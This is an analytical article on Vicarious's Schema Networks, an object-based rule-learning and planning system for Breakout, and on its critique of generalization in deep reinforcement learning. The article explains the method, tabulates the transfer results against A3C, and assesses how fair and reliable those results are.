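# Vicarious's Schema Networks and their critique of generalization in deep reinforcement learning

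## What did Vicarious say was missing from deep reinforcement learning?

Schema Networks are a computer system that learns the rules of a simple video game and uses them to plan its moves. Kansky, Silver and colleagues presented the system in *Schema Networks* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in August 2017. All ten authors worked at Vicarious, an artificial intelligence company in the San Francisco Bay Area. The paper also criticized deep reinforcement learning, the method behind the best-known game-playing programs of the time. The researchers trained one such program on the game Breakout and found that it played slightly altered versions badly. From this they drew a general conclusion about what such programs learn.

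### Learning to play Breakout

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Whatever it acts on is called the environment. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right near the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball towards rows of bricks at the top. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player earns points. In Vicarious' version, the player also loses points when the ball gets past the paddle. An RL agent is told none of this at the start. At each step it receives the current screen, picks an action such as "left" or "right", and then receives the next screen and any reward. Over a lot of play, it gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more reward.

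The usual formal description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of possible states of the game, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the probability of each reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. In Breakout, T describes the physics, such as how the ball bounces and how the paddle responds, and R describes the scoring. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent isn't given T or R, and its task is to find a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

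A model-based agent tries to learn how its environment responds to actions, or gets this information from its designers, and uses it to predict outcomes and choose actions, usually by planning ahead. A model-free agent learns directly which actions are good. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind published in 2015, is model-free. It trains a neural network to approximate a function Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. The network takes raw pixels as input, and its many layers are why the method is called "deep" RL. No part of the network is trained to predict the next screen.

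DQN was an advance because a single design learned 49 Atari games and reached human level or better on 29 of them, as Lake, Ullman and colleagues recount in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). But it started afresh on each game and needed about 924 hours of play per game, while the professional player in the comparison had about two hours of practice. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), a later model-free method from 2016, runs several copies of the agent in separate copies of the game and pools their experience in one network. One output, the actor, gives the probability of each action, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Kansky and colleagues considered A3C the best method of its family and made it their main comparison.

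Vicarious wanted to compare agents on transfer, the use of learning from one task on another. Zero-shot transfer is the strictest kind, since the agent must perform the changed task with no further training on it. A person who can play Breakout can also play it with the paddle a few pixels higher. A model-based agent has an obvious way to do the same. If the rules have not changed, its predictions still hold, and it can make a new plan for the new layout. A model-free agent has only the policy or values it learned on the old layout. It might still have learned something reusable, and much of the later dispute is about whether such agents do.

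### The company

D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010 to build software based on principles taken from the brain. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) described the aim as replicating the neocortex in computer code, and reported a $40 million funding round that included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Vicarious had raised $70 million in total when Mangalindan (2015) profiled it in *In development*. It had drawn attention in 2013 by announcing software that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Vicarious later put its total funding above $250 million, listed Jeff Bezos among its backers and called artificial general intelligence its "finish line". Alphabet bought the business in 2022 through its robotics company Intrinsic. According to Intrinsic's announcement at the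 time, Phoenix joined Intrinsic, while George and a smaller team joined DeepMind. George and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, a co-author of the 2017 paper, have since moved to the research organisation Astera. Its co-founder, McCaleb (2026), still lists poor generalization beyond the training data among the failings of current AI in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*.

### Three claims

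Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a companion essay for lay readers, puts the critique more bluntly than the paper does. Across the two texts, Vicarious makes an empirical claim, an explanatory claim and a prescriptive claim. Someone could accept the first and reject the other two.

Vicarious's empirical claim was that trained deep RL agents fail when a game changes slightly. The company trained an A3C agent on standard Breakout until it played expertly, then raised the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Without retraining, the agent coped badly. Vicarious generalized from this to state-of-the-art deep RL models as a class, saying that changes that look minor to a person leave them "confused and unable to recover". Its own zero-shot tests covered only one deep RL algorithm, so the broader claim relies on earlier research. Kansky and colleagues cite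 two 2016 papers for the view that model-free agents generalize little beyond their training. It is also debatable whether the changes to Breakout were slight, because they left the rules almost intact but altered the best policy considerably. The paper itself describes the altered layouts as requiring different policies for a high score.

According to Vicarious, A3C and other deep RL agents fail because they map patterns of pixels to actions and have no predictive model of cause and effect. Their play looks intelligent but consists of "stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues". Vicarious reasoned that a higher paddle would have given the agent no trouble if it had understood that the paddle makes the ball bounce, so the trouble it had showed that it lacked this understanding.

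I think that is too quick on its own terms, and the difficulty is already visible in the essay.

In the same passage, Kansky and colleagues say that A3C "overfits to a narrow strategy" suited to the version of the game it trained on. Overfitting is a different fault from lacking a causal model, and training on many paddle heights and wall positions might fix it without any change to the agent's design. The argument also holds only if an agent that knew the rules would play well. A3C has no planning step, so even if its network encoded something about how the ball moves, the agent would have no ready way to use that to play differently. The claim also fits model-free agents better than deep RL as a whole. Kansky and colleagues mention several attempts at model-based deep RL, and they call the progress limited but the direction promising.

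Vicarious said that general agents should represent objects and causes explicitly. Kansky and colleagues trace the weakness of model-free deep RL to its lack of assumptions about how the domain is structured, which is also what makes it attractive on a single game. They call causal learning and generalization from limited data "essential abilities on the path toward generally intelligent systems". Vicarious urged other researchers to consider similarly structured models and argued that learning straight from pixels is interesting only when it leads to representations that generalize.

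This is the most ambitious of the three claims and the hardest to establish with a game. If a Schema Network does well on altered Breakout, that shows only that explicit structure is enough for that task. To show that general agents need such structure, one would have to rule out other ways of building them. The two texts also differ on how much it helps to give A3C information about the objects on the screen along with the pixels. Vicarious called the resulting gain in generalization minor, while the paper concludes that such input can improve both training efficiency and generalization. The more an ordinary agent gains from information about objects, the weaker the case that it also needs explicit causal rules.

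### Where the idea came from

The essay's picture of a person who watches Breakout for a few seconds and sees a ball, a paddle and some bricks draws heavily on the work of Lake and colleagues, four cognitive scientists who argued that people learn games by building causal models of them. Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of the professional's result. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but one of them was still below 3.5% after two hours, not far above random play. Two of the four scientists watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched or beat the professional's score within about 20 minutes of practice. People can also take on a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every floe exactly once.

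Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the objects' colour or the goal would be devastating for a DQN without retraining, but they did not test this. Vicarious's experiments come close to such a test, though they mostly change the positions of objects rather than their colours or the goal. One reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of putting their own point. They were more careful than Vicarious about prescribing a solution, and took no position on whether designers must build in the missing ingredients or whether an agent could learn them.

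The word "schema" comes from Drescher's *Made-up minds* (1991), which describes the "schema mechanism", a program inspired by Jean Piaget's theory of how infants develop. The program learned the results of its own actions, including results that are rare in general but reliable under particular conditions, and it reproduced some early steps in an infant's discovery that objects persist. Kansky and colleagues credit it with inspiring the early development of their model. Unlike Drescher's program, which had to arrive at the idea of an object, a Schema Network relies on a separate vision system to find and track objects.

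Schema Networks' treatment of objects is closer to that of Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), who introduced the object-oriented MDP in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. In an object-oriented MDP, a state is a list of objects, each belonging to a class and having attributes such as position, and the rules apply to classes. In their standard example, a taxi on a grid, an ordinary agent has to learn separately at every location that it can't drive through a wall, while an object-oriented agent learns once that a taxi touching a wall to its north cannot move north and applies that rule to every such wall. When the researchers enlarged the grid so that it had 14.4 times as many states, their learning algorithm, DOORMAX, needed only 1.55 times as much experience, compared with almost 12 times as much for an algorithm without objects. DOORMAX also learned to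 cross the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall by an optimal route after 494 actions. Learning rules about objects in an Atari game was therefore not new in 2017, which seems to count against the remark by Kansky and colleagues that models of this type have traditionally not learned their transition rules.

Two lines of work from 2016 added object representations to neural networks. Interaction Networks learn to predict how objects move from the relations between pairs of them. Deep symbolic reinforcement learning combines deep RL with first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their properties. Kansky and colleagues considered both closely related to their own system, but said that both lacked a way to separate several possible causes of one event and a way to plan backward from a goal.

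Vicarious mainly means the first of these when it speaks of causality, which it defines as "the ability to reason about previous observations and explain away alternative causes". Explaining away a cause means believing in it less because another cause already accounts for the event. In Breakout, the ball may reverse direction because it hit a wall or because it hit a brick, and a learner needs to keep both possibilities. DOORMAX handles this badly because it assumes that each effect of a given action has a single condition. If the same effect occurs in different circumstances, DOORMAX removes whatever differed between them from the condition, so after one bounce off a wall and one off a brick, the condition would mention neither. (Diuk and colleagues note that another algorithm doesn't make this assumption, though they expect it to learn more slowly in many domains.) A Schema Network instead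 stores each cause as a separate rule and predicts the event if any of the rules applies.

Backward planning depends on keeping causes separate. The planner starts from a possible reward, such as the points for a particular brick, and searches for a rule that would produce it. The conditions of that rule become the next goals. For the ball to reach the brick, it must leave the paddle in the right direction, so the paddle must be in the right place when the ball comes down. The chain ends in an action the agent can take now. If the causes were merged into one overall prediction, the planner could still simulate the game forward, but it would have no particular cause to work back through.

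## How does a Schema Network learn a game and plan in it?

A program can plan backward from a brick to a paddle movement only if it has rules that it can search one at a time. In a Schema Network, a separate program first turns each screen into a list of labeled parts, and a learning algorithm then looks for rules that predict the next list from the current one. The planner uses those rules directly, so the system never trains a policy.

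### From the screen to entities

Kansky and colleagues call each tracked thing in the image an entity. It could be a whole object, an edge or a surface, depending on the vision system. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object was a separate entity. All entities share the same list of attributes, and each attribute is 1 if the entity has it and 0 if not. Breakout used 53 attributes to label objects and their parts, and each entity had exactly one of them: 21 were for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. Position is also an attribute, which the system codes as a set of yes-or-no variables.

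The paper takes this vision system as given. borea17, who wrote an independent online walk-through of the paper, describes the image parser as handcrafted and notes that it must know the full set of attributes beforehand. Vicarious anticipated this sort of complaint, saying that extracting entities from Atari games is not a hard vision problem. That seems fair for Breakout, but the learner starts with the screen already divided into bricks, paddle and ball, while a network trained on pixels has to learn that division.

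### Rules that apply anywhere on the screen

A schema is a rule that predicts one attribute, or a reward, at the next time step. It lists attributes that must be present now, called preconditions, and sometimes an action that the agent must take. All the preconditions have to hold, so a schema is a logical AND:

φ = AND(α₁, …, α_H, a)

Here each α is an entity's attribute that serves as a precondition, H is the number of preconditions, and a is the optional action. A schema is active when its preconditions hold. Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and the network joins them with an OR, so one active schema is enough to predict it.

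A precondition can only require that an attribute is present. An earlier draft by Kansky and colleagues also allowed preconditions that required an attribute to be absent. Without that option, some ordinary rules are awkward to express. In Vicarious's example, a paddle moves left when the player presses "left" and the space beside it is empty, so the system needs an attribute that stands for emptiness.

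Most of a Breakout screen stays still from one frame to the next, and the designers handled this with a special mechanism, the self-transition. For a position s that an entity now occupies, it is

Λ = AND(NOT φ₁, …, NOT φ_k, s)

where φ₁ to φ_k are the schemas that would move the entity away. The entity stays where it is unless one of them is active. When one is, the old position switches off, so the ball doesn't end up in two places at once. The complete prediction for a position is the OR of Λ and all the schemas that predict it. This is knowledge about space that the designers put in by hand. The system treats positions specially and has no information about what the other attributes mean.

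The system learns templates, called "ungrounded schemas", which refer to entities by their relative positions. A template might describe any brick with the ball next to it, wherever the brick is. The network then fills in the template for every suitable entity, place and time step, so a rule carries over to a new layout. If someone raises the paddle, the rule for a ball meeting a paddle still applies because it doesn't depend on the paddle's height. The designers chose this form, so the agent did not have to discover that physics is the same all over the screen. But each template covers only a fixed neighborhood around an entity, so the system couldn't learn a rule in which a switch in one corner opened a door in another.

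### Learning the rules

The agent plays the game and records what happens. For each entity at each time step, the system writes a row of zeros and ones with the attributes of that entity and of the positions around it. These rows form a table X. A column y records, for each row, whether the outcome of interest followed at the next step. Kansky and colleagues then look for rules that satisfy

y = NOT(NOT(X)W)1

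W is the table of rules. Each column is one schema, with a 1 for every attribute the schema requires. NOT(X) swaps zeros and ones to mark what is missing from each row. Addition here means OR, so multiplying by W gives a 1 wherever a row lacks something a schema requires. The outer NOT reverses this, leaving a 1 wherever a row has everything the schema requires. The final **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying by it joins the schemas with OR.

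The best W would be the one that minimizes

(1/D)·|y − f_W(X)|₁ + C·|W|₁

D is the number of rows and f_W(X) is the prediction from the formula above, so the first term is the share of rows that the rules get wrong. |W|₁ is the number of connections (ones in W). The constant C sets how much accuracy the learner gives up for simpler rules. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for all but very small games. For example, with 53 attributes and a neighborhood of three by three positions, each row would have 477 entries, and there would be 2⁴⁷⁷ possible versions of a single rule.

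Kansky and colleagues therefore add one rule at a time. In each round they keep only the rows for which the current rules predict nothing, and pick one where the outcome did occur. They then solve a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly, for a new rule w:

- minimize the sum of (1 − x_n)w over all rows with the outcome
- subject to (1 − x_n)w ≥ 1 for every row without the outcome
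- and (1 − x_n)w = 0 for the chosen row

The quantity (1 − x_n)w counts how many of the rule's preconditions row n lacks. The new rule must fit the chosen row and fail on every row without the outcome, so it can't produce a false positive on the recorded data. Within those limits, the program favors a rule that comes close to fitting many other rows with the outcome. A second program removes every precondition the rule doesn't need. The entries of w may be fractions, but they usually come out as 0 or 1, and a further step forces any that don't to 0 or 1. The process ends when the number of rules reaches a preset limit. None of these steps uses C.

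The paper gives the constraint on rows without the outcome as "> 1", and later descriptions repeat it. This appears to be a slip for "at least 1", because a rule already fails on a row that lacks just one of its preconditions.

A small made-up example shows the method at work. Each row describes a brick, and "contact" means that the ball is touching it.

| Row | Contact | Blue | Green | Red | Left half | Reward |
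|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Suppose the learner starts with row 1. The brick there is neither green nor red, so the rule can't require either color. Row 4 brought no reward and lacks only one of row 1's attributes, blue, so the rule must include "blue". (Under the printed constraint, row 4 would have to lack more than one precondition, and no rule would work.) Row 5 is blue and also brought no reward, so the rule also needs "contact" or "left half". "Left half" would exclude row 3, so the program chooses "contact". The first rule is "contact AND blue", which covers rows 1 and 3.

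That leaves row 2. The second rule must include "green" because of row 4, and "contact" because of row 6, where the brick is green but the ball isn't touching it. The rule is therefore "contact AND green". Together the two rules are correct on all six rows, and the learner has rightly ignored which half of the screen the brick is in.

Without row 6, nothing in the data shows that a green brick needs contact to bring a reward, so the simplifying step removes "contact" from the second rule and leaves only "green". The new pair of rules fits the five remaining rows perfectly and uses three connections instead of the correct pair's four. This makes it better by the learner's standard, even though it predicts a reward whenever a green brick is on the screen.

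### Planning with the rules

To plan, the system copies its rules, called schemas, across the next T time steps. This produces a factor graph with a variable for every attribute, action and reward at each step. The schemas link these variables, and each link either allows a combination of values or forbids it. A plan is an assignment of values to all the variables that starts from the current screen, breaks no rule and includes a reward. Kansky and colleagues treat the search for a plan as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which means finding a most probable assignment. Here every allowed assignment is equally probable, so any that includes a reward is a valid plan.

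The planner first makes a forward pass from the present to step T and marks which future attributes and rewards look reachable. It uses max-product belief propagation, an algorithm in which each variable exchanges messages with the variables it is linked to. The forward pass is fast but can mark unreachable attributes and rewards as reachable, because it does not track which possibilities exclude each other. In an example from Kansky and colleagues, an entity can move to position A or position B, and a reward requires such an entity in both positions at once. Each position is reachable, so the forward pass marks the reward as reachable, even though the entity can't be in both places.

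The planner next takes the soonest reward that looks reachable, sets it as the goal and works backward through the schemas to actions in the present. This depth-first search follows one line of choices until it succeeds or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it returns to an earlier choice and tries another. If the forward pass wrongly marked the reward as reachable, the search fails and the planner tries the next reward.

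Once the planner has a positive reward as its goal, it avoids as many negative rewards as it can without giving up that goal. If it can't reach any positive reward, it works backward from the earliest negative reward it predicts. The agent then carries out the plan, and the process starts again.

This procedure does not maximize total reward. Because the planner commits to the nearest positive reward before it accounts for losses, it could hit a brick now even if that made it impossible to save the ball later. It also does not account for anything beyond step T.

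The rules can also work with other planners. For a version of Space Invaders, Vicarious used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the model and adds up the rewards. This method only needs to run the rules forward, and Vicarious found that it played well. But rewards are easy to find in that game. For the puzzle game Sokoban, where they are rare, Vicarious went back to the backward planner.

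### A second version of the system

Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov, three researchers in Moscow, later built their own version and released the code. Their paper, *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), kept the learning algorithm but used it to learn rules that predict changes between frames. "Creating" schemas predict which attributes will appear, and "destroying" schemas predict which will disappear. All other attributes carry over unchanged.

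The Delta Schema Network (DSN) also fills in some details that the original paper leaves unclear. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and the 53 labels in the original include no velocity, so DSN reads two frames at a time. It has an attribute for empty space, and it adds the agent's action to each row of the data. It deletes any rule that new experience contradicts. Like the original, DSN relies on another program to identify the type of object each pixel belongs to.

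On standard Breakout, where the highest possible score was 36, DSN learned to play well but failed to clear all the bricks in some episodes. Gorodetskiy and colleagues explain that once the agent had opened a path to the top wall, the next reward was too far ahead for the planner to find. When they added a second ball without further training, the average score stayed about the same. Both results come from five runs. The similar score with two balls supports the claim that the rules transfer, but the test covers only one change to one game, and that change suits local rules because a second ball bounces just like the first.

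They also report that DQN needed far more time steps to reach the same performance. This evidence is weaker because they trained DQN only once, and deep RL results can vary a lot between runs. DSN also had the object labels, which a standard DQN does not get.

### Are the rules causal?

Kansky and colleagues say that their learning objective is designed to "understand causality". Whether it does depends on what counts as a causal model. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count any model that distinguishes an agent's interventions from its observations. The distinction matters because two things can occur together without one causing the other. If a light comes on whenever a switch moves, someone else may be controlling both. If the light also comes on when you flip the switch yourself at an arbitrary moment, the switch probably controls it.

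A Schema Network agent can do something similar, because it acts while it learns and, with a small probability at each step, acts at random. Its mistakes also tend to produce the data that corrects them. An agent that had learned the rule "green" would expect a reward for doing nothing, and when no reward came, the record of that failure would put row 6 back in the data. In real Breakout the gap would hardly arise, since the screen is full of green bricks that the ball isn't touching. Hidden causes aren't a concern either, because the vision system reports everything that matters in the game.

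The learning algorithm, however, doesn't distinguish between acting and observing. It treats an action as one more possible precondition, like the color of a brick, and keeps the simplest rule that fits. The planner chooses most of the agent's actions to suit the situation, so an action can appear to cause something that the situation would have produced anyway. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found that some of their learned rules depended on actions that had no effect on the outcome in the game, because those actions had coincided with the outcome during training. They dealt with this by making the planner search for plans that work despite such rules.

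The agent also can't test some things, such as what would happen if a brick had a different color. In one experiment, Kansky and colleagues made the reward depend on color and, during training, placed the bricks that carried a penalty at random. This broke the link between color and position, as a randomized trial would, but the researchers did the randomizing rather than the agent.

In a game that is fully visible and has no element of chance, rules that predict correctly in every situation will also correctly predict the effects of the agent's actions. It is therefore reasonable to call the rules causal when the agent has seen enough variety. This depends on the game and the data, because a coincidence can satisfy the learning criterion as easily as a cause can. In a world with hidden causes, even unlimited observation might not be enough to distinguish them.

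### Limits of the method

Kansky and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. States, actions and rewards are yes-or-no variables, the games are deterministic, and the system always has a correct list of the entities present. They planned to extend the method to continuous and random environments.

Randomness is a serious problem for the learning algorithm because a single counterexample can rule out a correct rule. If hitting a blue brick earned a point only nine times out of ten, "contact AND blue" would produce false positives, and the learner would have to add preconditions that happened to separate the hits that scored from those that didn't. The system removes directly contradictory records before learning, but in a random game those may be a large part of the data. borea17 points out that the formal model could represent a random environment, since its ANDs and ORs have probabilistic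 versions, even though the algorithm could not learn one.

Vicarious had to filter out unpredictable events to learn Space Invaders, where the enemies act partly at random. It defended its use of deterministic games by arguing that researchers had added randomness to Atari benchmarks to defeat agents that memorize, and that Schema Networks don't memorize. This argument addresses memorization but doesn't explain how the system would handle randomness. Vicarious also admitted that it chose deterministic games because its algorithms learned them more easily.

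A related weakness is that the planner looks for any possible future that contains a reward, and in a game of chance that future might depend on a lucky event that the agent can't bring about. Two of the original researchers later studied the general problem with other colleagues in *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024). They showed that MAP and the other standard kinds of inference are adequate for planning only when there is little randomness. Proper planning has to average over what might happen after each action and let later actions depend on what did happen, so they developed a separate form of inference to do this.

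## What did the tests on altered games show?

In their main experiment, Kansky and colleagues trained Schema Networks and A3C on ordinary Breakout, then tested both on altered versions without further training. Schema Networks scored much higher on all of them. This is good evidence that the learned rules transfer, but weaker evidence about deep RL, because the comparison covers only one algorithm and leaves out some of the numbers needed to judge it.

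### The altered games

The variants keep the physics of the ball and change what a good player has to do:

- In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher. The ball reaches it sooner, but an agent that knows what the paddle does to the ball should be able to adjust.
- In Middle Wall, a wall in the middle of the screen bounces the ball back, so the player has to aim around it. This tests whether the agent hits bricks on purpose.
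- In Random Target, hitting any brick in a group destroys the whole group, which then reappears in a random place. The agent can't rely on a shot that it has practiced.
- In Juggling, there are three balls and no bricks. The agent has to work out which ball it is about to lose, which is normally the lowest one moving down.
- In Half Negative Bricks, some colors of brick cost a point. They fill one half of the wall and the bricks that earn points fill the other. Kansky and colleagues designed this game to reveal whether an agent had learned what causes rewards.

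Random Target changes one rule of the ordinary game, so that hitting a brick also removes its neighbors, and the bricks then come back. A Schema Network would presumably predict this wrongly, but it replans after carrying out each plan, so it only needs to know that hitting a brick earns a point. An earlier draft by Kansky and colleagues also mentioned a version with moving obstacles, which required more training because its dynamics were new. The published paper omits that version.

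### The Breakout scores

The training and scoring methods favored A3C. Kansky and colleagues trained it for 200,000 frames on Standard Breakout, the game that the variants modify. They trained Schema Networks for half as many frames, on a version called Mini Breakout. Each agent had five training attempts. The Schema Network scores are averages over all five, while the A3C scores are averages over the best two.

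The table gives the average score per episode, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. Episodes lasted at most 2,500 frames.

| Game | A3C, images only | A3C, images and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
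| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

Schema Networks did about as well with a raised paddle or an added wall as on the standard game. Their Juggling score was close to zero, which is the highest possible score according to *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, Vicarious's guide to the code it released for these games.

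Kansky and colleagues point out that Schema Networks beat the better A3C agent by more than one standard deviation in every test. This is only just true in Juggling, where the lead is 17.41 points and the standard deviation is 17.39. They don't say whether the standard deviations measure variation between episodes or between training runs, or how many episodes they ran, so readers can't tell how precise the averages are. Two of the standard deviations, 17.44 and 5.02, each appear twice in the table beside different averages, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Even so, leads of 30 points on Offset Paddle and 26 on Middle Wall are hard to attribute to chance.

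A3C averaged 0.60 on Offset Paddle with a standard deviation of 20, so it probably did quite well in some cases and very badly in others.

A second experiment compared Schema Networks with Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C built for transfer. When a Progressive Network meets a new task, it freezes its trained network and adds a new copy of A3C, with connections that let the new copy use what the old one learned. Kansky and colleagues gave both systems 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout and then 45,000 frames of Middle Wall. The Progressive Network needed considerable time to learn the new layout, while the Schema Network played it well immediately and had nothing further to learn. The experiment tested learning speed, since a Progressive Network has to train on a new task before it can play it. The features A3C had learned on ordinary Breakout did not let the new copy learn Middle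 Wall quickly.

### Bricks that cost points

High scores on a new layout could come from several skills, so Kansky and colleagues designed Half Negative Bricks to isolate knowledge of causes. During training, hitting a brick added a point for six colors and subtracted a point for two, with the penalty bricks placed at random. In the test, an agent that had learned the effect of color should have aimed for the half of the wall that earned points. Kansky and colleagues concluded that Schema Networks did this, while A3C had no preference and scored near zero.

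The published scores support this only weakly, and the earlier draft has very different ones:

| Agent | Draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, images only | 5.95 ± 5.53 | −3.80 ± 7.55 |
| A3C, images and entities | −1.75 ± 6.93 | 1.55 ± 6.41 |
| Schema Networks | 6.34 ± 4.53 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

In the published results, Schema Networks scored 4.22 points higher than A3C with entities, which is less than either agent's standard deviation. The gap could still be reliable if it came from enough episodes, but the number of episodes is unknown.

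The draft is a bigger problem because its results differ from the published ones. In the draft, A3C with images alone came within 0.4 points of Schema Networks. Adding entity information lowered A3C's score in the draft but raised it in the published version. Kansky and colleagues had already written in the draft that A3C scored near zero, although one of its two scores was 5.95. Between versions, they changed the Schema Network training from 100,000 frames of a mini game to 200,000 frames of the same game that A3C used. Their description of the A3C training stayed the same, yet A3C's image-only score fell by almost ten points. They may also have changed the game or the agent. Whatever the reason, a result that changes this much between versions can't support a conclusion about whether A3C learns causes.

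The score also measures only indirectly what the experiment was meant to test. An agent could score near zero because color doesn't affect which bricks it aims for, or because it aims for the right bricks but misses them. If the agent loses points for missed balls, as in the standard game, poor catching would also lower the score. A count of how many bricks of each kind the agents hit would have separated these explanations.

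### Space Invaders

Vicarious reported a second comparison in its companion essay, using its own version of Space Invaders. The player shoots at aliens from the bottom of the screen and can shelter from their fire under bunkers. Vicarious altered the game by leaving only one or two aliens or by raising the bunkers by 3%. The highest possible score in the original game was 50. Standard deviations again follow the ± sign.

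| Game | A3C | Schema Networks | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 44.2 ± 11.60 | 46.5 ± 5.98 | −8.65 ± 12.21 |
| Single alien | 6.94 ± 6.52 | 9.7 ± 4.21 | 7.45 ± 6.49 (sign uncertain) |
| Double alien | 6.06 ± 9.68 | 10.7 ± 3.35 | 0.58 ± 13.17 (sign uncertain) |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 ± 17.64 | 45.4 ± 8.78 | −9.19 ± 12.77 |

Unlike the Breakout table, this one includes A3C's score on the game it trained on, so readers can see the effect of a change. With higher bunkers, A3C lost about 22% of its score and Schema Networks lost about 2%. That is a real difference in robustness, and 3% is a small change. But A3C kept more than three quarters of its score and still played far better than chance, so it wasn't "confused and unable to recover", as Vicarious described such agents.

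The results from the games with fewer aliens are harder to interpret. Both agents' scores fell steeply, probably because there was less to shoot. Random play has a positive score in both of these games but a negative one in the other two, so the essay may have left out a minus sign. If random play's score of 7.45 with one alien is correct, it beat A3C, whose training was no use there, but if the true score is −7.45, A3C was well above chance. The essay also omits how long either agent trained and, unlike the conference paper, was not peer reviewed.

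### The fairness of the comparison

The most awkward omission from the Breakout results is A3C's score on the standard game. Vicarious wrote that the agent reached "expert scores" but gave no number, so readers can't calculate how much it lost on each variant. If it scored 40 on the standard game, its 9.55 on Middle Wall is a very large drop, but if it scored only 15, the main finding is that A3C hadn't learned Breakout very well. The researchers must have been able to measure the standard score, since they had the trained agents.

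The Vicarious researchers also criticized DQN by name but didn't run it, and the DQN comparison by Gorodetskiy and colleagues covered only the standard game. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on this family of agents. Rusu and colleagues trained an improved descendant of DQN on three Atari games and tested it on the variants that the games' designers put on the original cartridges, 72 environments in all. The Breakout variants include a narrower paddle, an invisible wall of bricks, and a ball that passes through bricks. Zero-shot transfer from the basic game was sometimes substantial but very uneven, and combinations of changes had effects that the individual changes did not predict. This suggests that such agents are unreliable on altered games, though some of what they learn does carry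 over.

Rusu and colleagues chose the designers' variants partly to avoid accidentally biasing their experiment. Vicarious ran a greater risk of this because it built both the agent and the tests. Its variants suit a system that learns local rules about collisions. Vicarious said it wrote its own games so that it could make small changes to them, and it released the Breakout code so that others could run the same tests.

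Two outside critics thought the range of tests was too narrow. In gotcha!'s *This New Atari-Playing AI Wants to Dethrone DeepMind*, a news article from the time of the conference, Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind said he wanted proof that the system could do more than beat several versions of Breakout. He noted that DeepMind had tested its agent on dozens of games. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that an Atari player sees the whole scene, while a robot in an apartment doesn't. He also thought "intuitive physics" was a grand name for modeling how a ball bounces in one game. These objections to the broader claims about general intelligence are fair, but they don't affect the finding that A3C did badly on altered Breakout.

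A more direct complaint is that Schema Networks started with the objects already identified. Kansky and colleagues anticipated this and gave the second version of A3C 34 extra image channels on top of the usual three for color. Four marked each pixel's object type, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle. Unlike Schema Networks, A3C didn't get labels for the parts of bricks, but the researchers argued that these were irrelevant and that leaving them out could only help.

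This is a reasonable control for the information each system received, but the form of that information still differed. Schema Networks received a list of entities that their templates could use directly, while A3C received extra image layers and had to learn how to use them from 200,000 frames.

Vicarious called the benefit of giving A3C extra channels of entity information minor, while the paper was more positive. The information raised A3C's score by 10.5 points on Offset Paddle and cut its losses in Juggling by more than half. It made no difference on Random Target, and on Middle Wall the score was slightly lower. The two games where it helped depend mainly on getting the paddle to the ball, and most of the extra channels described the paddle. The other two games depend on aiming. "Minor" understates the Juggling result, although A3C remained far behind Schema Networks in every game.

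Even with this control, the comparison is between two whole systems. Schema Networks have explicit rules, templates that work at any position, and a planner, all of which A3C lacks. Kansky and colleagues did not test an agent that planned with a neural network instead of rules, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage comes from causal rules and how much from planning.

### An agent with much more training

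A3C may also have done badly because it had too little training. The usual limit in Atari research is 200 million steps, according to Rusu and colleagues, a thousand times the number of frames A3C received. But Vicarious's games may be easier to learn than the originals, and Kansky and colleagues reported that training for Half Negative Bricks ran until the agents stopped improving. They did not report this for the main Breakout comparison.

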